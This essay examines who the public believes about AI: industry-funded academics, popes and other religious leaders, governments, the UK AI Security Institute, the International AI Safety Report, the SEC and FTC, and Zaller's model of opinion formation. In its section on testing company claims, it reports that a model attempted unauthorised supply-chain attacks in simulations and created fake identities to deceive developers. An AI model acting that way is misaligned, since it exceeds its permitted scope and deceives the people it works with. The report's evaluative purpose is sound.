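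Many academics who study AI have ties to the companies that sell it. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla reported in 2021 that, at four leading universities, more than half of the AI faculty who disclosed their funding had received some from large technology companies. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had at least one industry author, up from 22% in 2000. Some professors have also worked for these companies, including LeCun, who held a chair at New York University and a senior job at Meta at the same time, and Hinton, who divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google.

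To show what such ties can do, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies with non-profit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that anyone distorted results, since companies may pay mainly for studies of drugs they expect to do well. Either way, a reader should be less impressed by a favourable conclusion when the drug's maker has paid for the study.

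With AI, it is harder to tell which way funding might bias researchers. A professor with a company grant might play down the dangers of AI or exaggerate its powers. Donors who fear a catastrophe also fund research, and AI Impacts has been accused of biasing its survey to please them. It replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone. That is a fair answer to an accusation of rigging, but donors can also shape a field by choosing which questions to fund, even if they don't influence the answers.

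Disclosure is the usual remedy for conflicts of interest, but it can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration. A funding disclosure in an AI paper may therefore lead readers to trust the paper too much.

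In Eom and colleagues' survey of Americans, 52% supported industry funding for AI research and 47% supported federal funding. People who support industry funding may still doubt the research it pays for.

### An expert on what?

A computer scientist with no conflicts of interest is still a layperson on much of what journalists ask about AI. For example, one warning is that AI will put bookkeepers out of work and that their anger will damage democracy. An AI researcher can judge whether software will soon do bookkeeping well. Economists are the ones to ask whether firms will then dismiss their bookkeepers, and political scientists are the ones to ask how the bookkeepers will vote.

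Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers, taken together, gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a gap of 69 years makes little sense. Some respondents may have considered whether employers would adopt the machines, although they were told not to. People who know AI well evidently don't have a settled view of what it means for jobs, and quoting only one of these dates hides that.

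Experts also have no special authority over values. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 things AI might do, with each person rating 15. The experts thought these developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They may well know more about the risks, but they also gave risk less weight, relative to benefit, when judging whether a development was good or bad overall. The public can accept AI experts' estimates of the risks and still decide that the risks aren't worth taking, as a patient can with a doctor's figures for an operation.

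### Professors who take sides

Academics who comment on politics usually lose some credibility. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) studied nearly 98,000 US academics on Twitter between 2016 and 2022. They found that 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users.

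Researchers showed 1,700 Americans invented profiles of scientists with political posts based on real ones. Respondents found strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible. They rated moderate Republican scientists 9% less credible and moderate Democratic scientists 7% less. Another 2,000 people gave similar results. Much of the drop in credibility came from respondents on the other political side. For example, Democrats rated Democratic scientists about as highly as neutral ones but trusted Republican scientists less.

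These are effects on how credible scientists seem, and may not reflect how reliable they are. A post about abortion is very weak evidence of whether its author understands neural networks. The experiment also doesn't show how professors' credibility changes when they campaign on their own subject. Alabrese and colleagues cite an earlier study in which climate scientists who advocated policies lost hardly any credibility, except when they supported nuclear power. An AI professor who argues for a safety law is in a similar position, and probably risks little credibility while opinions on AI remain only loosely tied to party.

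## Do religious leaders sway opinion on AI?

Religious leaders can probably sway opinion on AI, but only slightly and mostly among people who already lean toward their views. The best evidence comes from Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on climate change. Researchers surveyed Americans before and after it and found small changes that differed between liberals and conservatives.

Surveys of whom people trust on AI often leave out the clergy. CARMA's list of seven kinds of speaker, for example, included unions and online creators but no religious leaders. A pope is also an unusual speaker on AI because few people think he has technical knowledge or a commercial motive.

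### What a pope can teach about AI

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter of teaching from the pope to the Church) "on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Catholics are supposed to embrace an encyclical's teachings sincerely, but some of its more specific assertions can count as "prudential judgments", as Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020) explain in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States*. Catholics have more room to disagree with those.

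Within days of his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had taken his name partly from Leo XIII, who wrote about the rights of factory workers in 1891. He said that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.

The Vatican had also set out a position under Francis. In January 2025, two of its departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI that carries less authority than an encyclical. Evidence could refute only some of the note's claims.

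| Subject | Factual claim | Moral claim |
|---|---|---|
| Work | AI can take away workers' skills and put them under automated surveillance | AI should assist human judgment, not replace it |
| Power | A few companies control the main AI systems | That power should serve the common good |
| War | Some weapons can find and strike targets without a person directly intervening | No machine should ever choose to take a human life |
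| Dignity | AI performs tasks but does not understand as people do | A person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements |

A labour economist can check the first factual claim and knows more about it than any pope does. No test score could refute the last moral claim, however capable AI becomes. A listener who values the Church's moral tradition therefore has a reason to listen to the pope on dignity, even though he is not a computer scientist.

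Leo also makes the factual claim in *Magnifica Humanitas* that AI systems remain mysterious in important ways, even to the people who train them. Researchers at AI companies agree, but their agreement is little extra evidence for the claim if the Vatican learned it from them.

### Olah at the Vatican

Leo presented the encyclical himself, which no pope had done before, according to National Catholic Reporter (2026). Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, sat among the cardinals and theologians. Olah is a billionaire and an atheist, and he leads a team that studies what happens inside AI models.

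Olah argues in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026) that every leading AI company, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He lists the need to make money, the need to stay at the front of research, geopolitical pressure, and pride and ambition. He says good intentions don't remove these influences, so the companies need critics who are "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

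This argument doesn't require anyone to lie. An engineer whose company needs a new model by spring may sincerely come to think the model is safe enough. A bishop stands outside the industry and has no such deadline, which makes him a useful critic. But he can still be wrong, because he knows much less about the model and the Church has its own interests, including staying relevant.

Olah then put three questions to the Church. He asked how people in poor countries could share in the gains from AI when a handful of wealthy nations develop it, and said no mechanism for this exists. He also asked what it would mean for people and families to flourish once AI models are everywhere. His last question was about the models themselves. He said his team had found evidence of introspection in them, and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", but that he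 didn't know what this meant.

One could also see the event as a company borrowing the Church's standing. AI companies rank near the bottom in surveys of who should make decisions about AI, and one of them, Anthropic, shared a platform with the pope. Anthropic describes Olah's appearance as part of its initiative to widen the conversation about AI, and it already markets itself as careful. Talk of joy and grief inside a model can make the product sound remarkable, even when the speaker means to admit his ignorance.

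Olah's choice of questions gives this reading some support, since all three presuppose that companies will keep building AI. He didn't ask the Church whether Anthropic should train its next model, or how quickly. His admission about incentives is a statement against interest, but a mild one, because it applies equally to every competitor and he named no decision that Anthropic had got wrong.

None of this shows that Olah was insincere. AI companies lack Leo's reputation for goodwill, but the Church also had something to gain from Olah's technical expertise, which Leo lacks. How much the invitation benefits the public depends on what the Church does with it. If Vatican officials criticise a particular decision by Anthropic and the company reverses it, Olah will have got the critics he asked for. But he also spoke of "a long collaboration", and close collaborators can find it hard to stay critical.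 Karpf has roughly the same worry about the outside evaluators.

### Baptists, rabbis and imams

Other religious bodies had taken positions on AI before Leo's encyclical. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles signed by evangelical leaders. The signers accepted AI in warfare as long as people oversee any lethal action, but denied that anyone can delegate moral responsibility for war to a machine. They also said that people shouldn't use AI to justify moving toward lives of pure leisure. In 2023 the full convention passed a resolution urging Christians to help shape the technology early instead of reacting after it had affected their churches.

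The Southern Baptist position overlaps considerably with the Vatican's, given how much the two churches disagree about. Southern Baptists are mostly conservative, so a conservative American who hears a religious warning about AI may well hear it from someone who shares his politics.

The Vatican has also gathered support from other faiths. In 2020 its Pontifical Academy for Life launched the *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, which sets out principles such as transparency and accountability. Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed in January 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions followed in Hiroshima in 2024. Their signatures are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because they endorsed a text that the Vatican had already written, whereas the Baptists wrote their own. The companies committed themselves to little by signing, since the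 document sets no penalty for breaking the principles.

### What happened after Francis spoke on climate

Francis released *Laudato Si'* on 18 June 2015. In it he argued that there was "a very solid scientific consensus" that the climate was warming, and that Christians had a duty to protect the environment.

A month after the encyclical's release, fewer than one in three Americans, and only 40% of Catholics, were aware of the pope's efforts to make global warming a priority for the Church, according to AP-NORC's *Speaking Out on Global Warming* (2015). Among people who had attended a religious service since the release, 22% had heard about the encyclical from the person leading the service. Most Americans thought it appropriate for a pope to take a public position on global warming, but very few saw it as a religious issue, according to NORC's *New Survey On Americans' Views On Papal Encyclical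 On Climate Change* (2015).

Low awareness limits how much any encyclical can change national opinion. If 30% of people hear about it and one in twenty of them change their minds, national opinion moves by 1.5 points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it would probably miss the change.

The most favourable results come from Edward Maibach and colleagues, who surveyed the same Americans in spring 2015 and again in early October, after Pope Francis had visited the United States. They concluded in the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *The Francis Effect* (2015) that his teaching had helped increase public engagement with global warming. Between the surveys, the share of Americans who said global warming was happening rose from 62% to 66%, and the share of Catholics who said so rose from 64% to 74%, according to Quartz's *The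 Pope Francis effect*. The share of Catholics who were certain of it rose from 31% to 44%, according to Religion News Service's *Pope moves needle on global warming a little* (2015).

Commonweal notes that 222 of the 905 people in the sample were Catholic. If Catholics were about a quarter of the sample and rose by ten points, everyone else rose by only about two, so it is plausible that something had affected Catholics in particular. But ten points among 222 people is a net change of about 22 people. When Maibach and colleagues asked Catholics directly, 50% said the pope's position had not influenced their views at all, 23% said "a little", and 12% said "some" or "a lot".

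A different survey that autumn, the National Surveys on Energy and Environment, found no special effect on Catholics. In it, 15% of Americans said the encyclical had made them more convinced that the planet was warming and that people needed to act, while 3% said it had made them less convinced. National Catholic Reporter found identical figures for Catholics. However, people are often poor judges of what changed their minds. Brookings' *The Francis effect on the greenhouse effect* also cautions that the survey measured opinion only once, while Francis was constantly in the news.

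### Liberals and conservatives

Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, looked for an effect much sooner after the encyclical's release. They interviewed 1,381 people by telephone in the week beforehand and 1,374 in the two weeks after, then compared the 851 who had heard of the encyclical or the plan for it with the 1,904 who hadn't.

Liberals who had heard of Pope Francis's climate encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who hadn't, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Views on whether climate change would hit the poor hardest split the same way, and Catholics followed the same pattern as everyone else. Conservative Catholics who knew of the encyclical also found Francis less credible on the moral duty to address climate change than those who didn't. Li and colleagues think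 they resolved the conflict between their pope and their party by judging the pope less credible.

The differences were small. A typical standardised coefficient was about 0.1, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in people's answers. It is also unclear whether the encyclical polarised people or reached people who were already polarised. People with strong opinions about climate change follow the subject in the news, so they are more likely to hear that a pope has written about it.

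To check this, Li and colleagues used 602 people they had interviewed before and after the release. The 175 who learned of the encyclical between the two interviews did not become significantly more polarised on climate change, but conservatives again tended to rate the pope as less credible. There is therefore fairly good evidence that politics affected how people saw Francis as a speaker, and weak evidence that he drove conservatives further from his position on the climate. A sample this small could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

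Asheley Landrum and colleagues (2017) analysed the same panel, in work described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Boosted His Credibility on Climate Change, Especially Among Liberals*. They found that the encyclical had no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was, but it had an indirect effect through the pope's credibility. People who knew of the encyclical, mostly liberals, came to see Francis as more credible on the subject, and people who found him more credible were more concerned. The causation may run partly the other way, because people who have become more worried about the climate for other reasons will tend to think better of a pope who agrees with them.

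Landrum and colleagues found that Catholics who had heard of the encyclical rated Francis's credibility on the issue no differently overall from those who hadn't. This is consistent with Li's result, since higher ratings from liberal Catholics and lower ones from conservatives would cancel out.

All these studies observed who happened to hear the message. In a separate experiment, researchers randomly chose which of 1,212 American adults would be briefly exposed to Francis in a survey. The exposure made people, especially Republicans, more likely to see climate change as a moral issue. It also increased Democrats' sense of personal responsibility for causing climate change and dealing with it. The effects were stronger among people who already knew the pope's views, so the exposure probably worked by reminding them of what they had heard. About 44% of the sample knew nothing about those views.

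The Republican result does not necessarily contradict Li's, because a person can accept that an issue is a moral one without worrying about it more. The experiment also presented Francis without the hostile commentary of June 2015, when conservatives who heard about the encyclical in the news often also heard that it was bad science or bad economics.

Timing probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Li's second survey ended on 2 July, when that argument was at its height. Maibach's came three months later, after a popular visit. Maibach's optimistic figures are also mostly averages across the parties, which can rise even if some conservatives move the other way. Landrum and Vasquez (2020) reviewed all of these studies in *Polarized U.S. publics, Pope Francis, and climate change*. They found strong evidence that liberals and conservatives responded differently, but only correlational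 evidence that concern rose overall. The rise was small and may have been temporary.

### Facts, duties and action

To find out what exactly the pope had changed, Schonfeld and Winter-Levy used survey data from March and October 2015 to compare Catholics who went to church at least once a week with everyone else. The regular churchgoers became more supportive of action on climate change relative to the others, and the difference was statistically significant. They also became more likely to call global warming a religious issue (p = 0.067), and the sceptics among them became more certain that it was happening (p = 0.079), though both results narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05.

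Among these churchgoers, people who had become surer of the facts also wanted more action. Coming to see warming as a religious issue made much less difference. This is surprising, since a pope has authority over duties, not temperature records. Before the encyclical, regular churchgoers didn't trust Francis as a source on global warming significantly more than other people did. However, the comparison isn't an experiment, and believing the facts is more closely tied to wanting action. Anyone who decides a danger is real has an obvious reason to want something done, while a Catholic could call it a religious issue and think the remedy is prayer or a simpler life.

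Religious leaders may achieve more by prompting people who already agree with them to act than by persuading sceptics. In *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans*, Myers, Roser-Renouf and colleagues (2017) looked at whether concern led to four kinds of activism: rewarding companies for their climate record, punishing them for it, contacting officials, and being willing to join a campaign.

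Each extra point of concern multiplied the odds of having rewarded a company by about 1.6 among people who had heard little of the pope's message, and by about 2.6 among those who had heard a lot. The pattern was similar for willingness to join a campaign and, less certainly, for punishing companies. For contacting officials, which takes more effort, the difference could have been due to chance. Hearing more of the message showed no effect among people who weren't already concerned.

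Myers and colleagues relied on people's own reports of what they had heard and done, and someone who exaggerates one may exaggerate the other. They accounted for what each person had reported doing in the spring, which partly corrects for this. The result also fits Landrum's description of a pope who influenced the people already on his side.

### Leo's better odds, and the risk to them

Leo had an advantage over Francis because there was much less of a party line on AI than there had been on climate change. By 2015 American conservatives had a settled position on climate change, and Catholic politicians were ready to defend it against the pope. Li and colleagues recount that Jeb Bush, then running for president, said he didn't get economic policy from his pope, and that the former senator Rick Santorum suggested "leaving science to scientists". On AI, Walter and colleagues' surveys found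 that ideology explained very little of how people saw AI scientists.

That advantage may not last. In September 2026, Leo said the experts' warnings were not "fake news", which put him at odds with Trump, who had called the safety concerns a hoax. If Republicans come to see AI safety as the other party's cause, the 2015 results suggest that conservatives, including some Catholics, will find the pope less credible on AI. The results give less reason to expect that he would push their opinions of AI itself further from his own.

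The remark was also more a factual claim than a moral one. He vouched for the specialists and made no forecast of his own, so Santorum's advice would be an odd objection. But Francis had also cited the scientific consensus and still drew the same complaint. If Schonfeld and Winter-Levy are right about how popes influence policy views, a short remark that the danger is real could build more support for AI regulation than a long teaching on human dignity, at least among Catholics who often attend church.

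Measuring Leo's own effect would require interviewing the same people before and after 25 May 2026. A survey that began later would have the same problem Li had, because Catholics who already worried about AI were probably the most likely to notice that the pope had written about it. Researchers can still run an experiment at any time by attributing one passage on AI and work to Leo, Olah, a labour economist or no one. They could then ask Republicans and Democrats separately whether they believe the passage's factual claims and whether they accept the duty it describes.

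## Are governments and regulators believed on AI?

Most Americans doubt that their government will handle AI well, and how strongly they doubt it depends partly on which party is in power. Some public bodies deserve more trust than the government as a whole because they can check what companies say and, in a few cases, punish them for lying.

Pollsters mostly ask about "the government" as a whole, but a senator, a fraud investigator and a civil servant who tests AI models know different things and have different reasons to distort the truth.

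| Speaker | Where its knowledge comes from | What it can do | What might bias it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected politicians | Briefings, hearings, lobbyists | Pass laws, direct agencies, demand evidence through committees | Elections, party, donors |
| Enforcement agencies | Internal documents and testimony, by legal order | Sue, fine, settle | Leaders whom politicians appoint, a preference for winnable cases |
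| Technical institutes | Their own tests of models that companies share | Publish, advise | The need to keep companies' goodwill, budgets that depend on the risk looking serious |
| International panels | Published research | Summarise, advise | The governments that pay for them and nominate members |

Enforcement agencies and congressional committees can demand evidence from an unwilling company, but they seldom test new models themselves. The institutes test new models, but they need the company's agreement.

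### Confidence changes sides

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares surveys from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and February 2026, a year into Trump's second term. The table shows the percentage of US adults with little or no confidence in each body, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All | Republicans | Democrats |
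|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |

Distrust of the government rose by five points overall, rising by 20 points among Democrats but falling by nine among Republicans.

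Someone could give opposite answers in the two years without changing their views, because "the government" had come to mean different people. A Democrat who wanted strict rules had some reason to trust Biden's appointees to write them, and less reason after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model, the government's perceived benevolence and integrity probably changed more than its perceived ability.

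But few people follow AI regulation closely, so many respondents may have answered along party lines. The gap between the parties also widened on companies, from one point to 12, which suggests this, since the election did not change who ran OpenAI or Google. Perhaps Democrats had come to see the industry as Trump's ally, or perhaps people's general feeling about how the country was going affected their answers on both government and companies.

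Even so, most Republicans lacked confidence in a government run by their own party. They had been more trusting a year earlier, in March 2025, when 54% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 38% did not, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. The earlier question was about "the U.S." rather than its government, which may explain some of the 23-point rise in distrust, but probably not all of it.

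In a CBS News poll of 2,064 adults in May 2026, two-thirds thought government policy would certainly or probably not make sure that people use AI appropriately. Most Democrats and independents held this view, while Republicans were divided. Large majorities of respondents also thought companies were promoting AI to gain power and to replace workers.

### Brussels, Washington and Beijing

People in other countries also tend to trust their government more on AI regulation if they support the party in power. Pew surveyed 28,333 people outside the United States and 3,605 Americans in early 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55% across 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI. The share ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India, and in most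 of the countries it was higher among supporters of the governing party.

In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, a median of 53% of people across the countries surveyed trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The EU has the most extensive AI law of the three, and its record could explain part of its lead. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because people in the same country judged the same laws and officials very differently, and probably few had studied either. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it on AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. The gap for the United States was similar in Turkey, at 57% among people who viewed it favourably and 12% among those who didn't. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States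 on AI, compared with 15% on the left. In the United States, Democrats trusted the EU more than their own country.

If trust in a regulator mostly follows liking for the country behind it, the 2025 figures may already be out of date. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026), which covers about three dozen countries, reports that many publics had come to prefer China and that more had confidence in Xi Jinping than in Trump. Trust in China to regulate AI, which was 27% in 2025, may have risen since then without any change in Chinese regulation.

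### Testing what companies say

The UK's AI Security Institute, a directorate of a government department, tests advanced AI models, often before release. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". The institute tested Astra before its release and reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than Sol did, and created fake identities to deceive software developers.

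Both statements could be true, because the institute simulated one kind of situation with the filters that normally block such behaviour switched off, while OpenAI was summarising a whole set of tests. But without the institute, the public would have had only the company's word and would not have known about this exception to "better aligned".

Publishing this result also went mildly against the institute's own interest, because it needs OpenAI's cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. That cooperation lapsed for a while in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers until it could make sure the systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White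 House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute published its findings on Astra four days after news of the request broke.

The Trump administration reversed the request in October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports. The 17-day interruption showed that the institute's access depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies.

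Voluntary access can also distort an institute's published record. Suppose companies build nine models and can guess which three would fail a safety test. If they submit only the other six, the institute will accurately report that all six passed, even though a third of the nine models are unsafe. Readers therefore need to know which models the companies withheld, as well as how the others did.

The institute's own interests deserve some scrutiny too, because a body that studies AI's dangers can raise money more easily when it finds them. On 1 December 2026, the institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts, without human help. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra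 ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences.

The AI Security Institute disclosed weaknesses in that test that anyone trying only to frighten people would have left out. No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The abstract of the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also warns that the testers had disabled the model's safeguards, so the results don't reflect how it performs in public use. These disclosures are a better reason to believe the institute than its official status, since British ministers also had official status when they assured the public that beef was safe during the mad cow crisis.

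### A report by a hundred experts

The *International AI Safety Report* is AI's closest equivalent to the reports of the UN's climate panel. Governments commissioned it after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025, and more than 100 to the second, in February 2026. About 30 countries, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominated members of an advisory panel, but the writers had the final say over the text. The British government pays for the report, and the AI Security Institute houses the staff who organise it.

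The hundred names on the report should not be counted as independent opinions, for the reason Goldman gives about experts who follow one another. The report also summarises existing research and includes no tests of its own. Much of what is known about the newest models comes from the companies or from evaluators they gave access to, so the report depends indirectly on the companies' consent.

The report's strength is that people who disagree had to accept the same description of the evidence. Bengio thinks a catastrophe is quite possible, and the advisers on the first edition included both Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising AI hype. The report describes where experts disagree, including on how likely people are to lose control of AI, which is more informative than a single compromise figure.

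The United States backed the first edition of the report but not the second. This is a political fact and is almost no evidence about the report's accuracy, although the Pew figures suggest it could affect who believes the report.

### Fines for false claims

*AI washing* means exaggerating how much AI a product uses or how well the AI works. Regulators can prove this kind of hype most easily because it concerns a product that already exists. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) acts against firms that mislead investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against firms that deceive consumers.

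One of the SEC's first cases over AI claims was against Delphia, a Toronto investment adviser. Delphia told the public that it used clients' data to make its AI smarter, so it could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". Clients could not check this, because the investments might do well without any AI or badly with it. SEC examiners, who have the right to inspect an adviser's records, looked into the claim in 2021. Delphia conceded that it had neither used its clients' data this way nor built an algorithm to do so. The firm corrected some of its documents but kept making similar claims in its advertising until 2023. In March 2024 it agreed to pay $225,000, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

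The case shows how an agency can earn credibility on AI without being able to forecast where it is heading. The examiners only needed to know whether a particular algorithm existed.

The fine was probably too small to deter other firms from lying. If the SEC catches one such lie in ten, a $225,000 penalty costs a liar $22,500 on average, and a false claim that attracts a few wealthy clients could easily be worth more. Criminal charges are a stronger deterrent. In 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. They allege he claimed AI was making purchases that contract workers in the Philippines completed by hand.

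The FTC has brought similar cases. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate when an independent test had found 53% accuracy, barely better than chance. But the FTC's priorities depend on who leads it. In December 2025 it cancelled a Biden-era order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, and cited Trump's AI policy as a reason.

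These powers are of little use against forecasts. An agency can prove that an algorithm doesn't exist, but it can't yet disprove a prediction that AI will cure most diseases within ten years or that it will kill everyone. Regulators can therefore do least about the largest claims about AI, both hopeful and frightening.

The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI bears more directly on the dispute over safety. In October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later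 that month and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

The commission can subpoena evidence that a company would rather withhold, which the British institute has no way to see. It could then compare what executives told the public about an incident with what their engineers wrote at the time. But a subpoena isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and the documents may stay confidential unless the commission brings a case.

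People might not believe the commission's conclusions. Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, and his administration has fought Anthropic in public. Many Democrats might see a finding against the company as revenge, while a finding in its favour would be more persuasive because it would be unexpected. The documents would help in either case, since people can judge them without trusting the commissioners.

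### Does trust in government mean support for rules?

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to test whether people who trust the government want it to regulate AI. It found only qualified support for this idea.

People who trusted governments more tended to be less supportive of slowing AI down, with a correlation of −0.28. When Bullock and colleagues controlled for people's backgrounds and their trust in AI companies and in AI itself, the relationship became slightly positive. A rise of one standard deviation in trust in governments went with a rise of 0.09 in support for slowing down.

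The sign changes because some people are trusting in general. People who trusted governments also tended to trust companies (the correlation was 0.68), and people who trust the companies see less need for restraint. Trust in government therefore looks like a reason to oppose regulation until the analysis separates the two kinds of trust.

Bullock and colleagues' main result is larger, at 0.23, but two of the three questions in the index behind it are about whether governments have the *power* to regulate AI. Someone can think a government is able to stop AI companies without trusting it to do so wisely. Perceived risk mattered much more than any kind of trust. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk was associated with an increase of about half a standard deviation in support for slowing down.

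For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms predicted whether people thought AI needed regulation. Average agreement that it did was 5.28 on a seven-point scale, and every country's average was above the midpoint. The questions in the two surveys also differed, and a person can agree that AI "requires regulation" but still oppose a slowdown or a ban.

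Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of randomly varied proposals for AI rules and asked them to choose one from each pair. Overall, people chose proposals from governments about three percentage points more often than proposals from technology firms, and the preference was stronger among those who trusted their government. However, Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

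These experiments show that the author of a proposal affects people's choices, but they can't show that trust in government does, because researchers can't randomly assign people to trust their government. People who trust it may differ in other, unmeasured ways. Wanting strict rules could also lead people to trust a government that promises them. A campaign to raise trust in regulators might therefore not increase support for regulation, even where the two are correlated in a survey.

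People with little confidence in government don't necessarily oppose AI rules. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, even the people who trusted technology firms most still slightly preferred that governments write the rules. Americans who doubt both may choose government because voters can remove it.

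## How do politicians and news media shape which warnings are heard?

Politicians and journalists affect which warnings about AI people hear and whether those warnings seem partisan. In the United States, AI risk has begun to look like a liberal issue. Since 2023, liberals have become much more concerned that AI will end humanity, while conservatives' concern has hardly changed. This gap opened before Trump called such fears a hoax.

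### From a speech to an opinion poll

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, the political scientist John Zaller (1992) described three steps between what leaders say and what people tell pollsters. First, people *receive* a message, meaning they come across it and understand it. Those who follow politics receive far more messages than those who don't. Next, they *accept* or reject the message. People resist messages that clash with their political loyalties, but only if they notice the clash, often because of a cue from political elites. Finally, when a pollster asks a question, people *sample* from what they have accepted. Most have no finished opinion, so they answer from whatever comes to mind.

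An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose every voter starts with one reason to worry about AI and one reason not to, and political leaders then issue ten warnings. Attentive voters hear eight of them and inattentive voters hear two. If the warnings come from both parties, nobody has a partisan reason to reject them. An attentive voter now has nine reasons to worry and one not to, while an inattentive voter has three reasons to worry and one not to. If voters answer a pollster based on whichever of their reasons comes to mind at random, the attentive voter will say she is worried 90% of the time and the inattentive voter 75% of the time.

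Now suppose that Democratic leaders issue all ten warnings and Republican leaders issue ten reassurances. Attentive voters hear eight of each and accept only the eight from their own party. Inattentive voters hear two of each and accept all four, because they don't notice who is speaking.

| Chance of saying "worried" | Both parties warn | Democrats warn, Republicans reassure |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive Democrat | 90% | 90% |
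| Attentive Republican | 90% | 10% |
| Inattentive voter of either party | 75% | 50% |

When political leaders agree, everyone's opinions shift in the same direction, and attentive people's shift the most. If leaders disagree, the opinions of attentive people diverge, while those of inattentive people don't change. Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most leaders of both parties backed the war, support was higher among attentive people, whether they were liberal or conservative. By 1970, leaders had divided over the war, and so had attentive liberals and conservatives.

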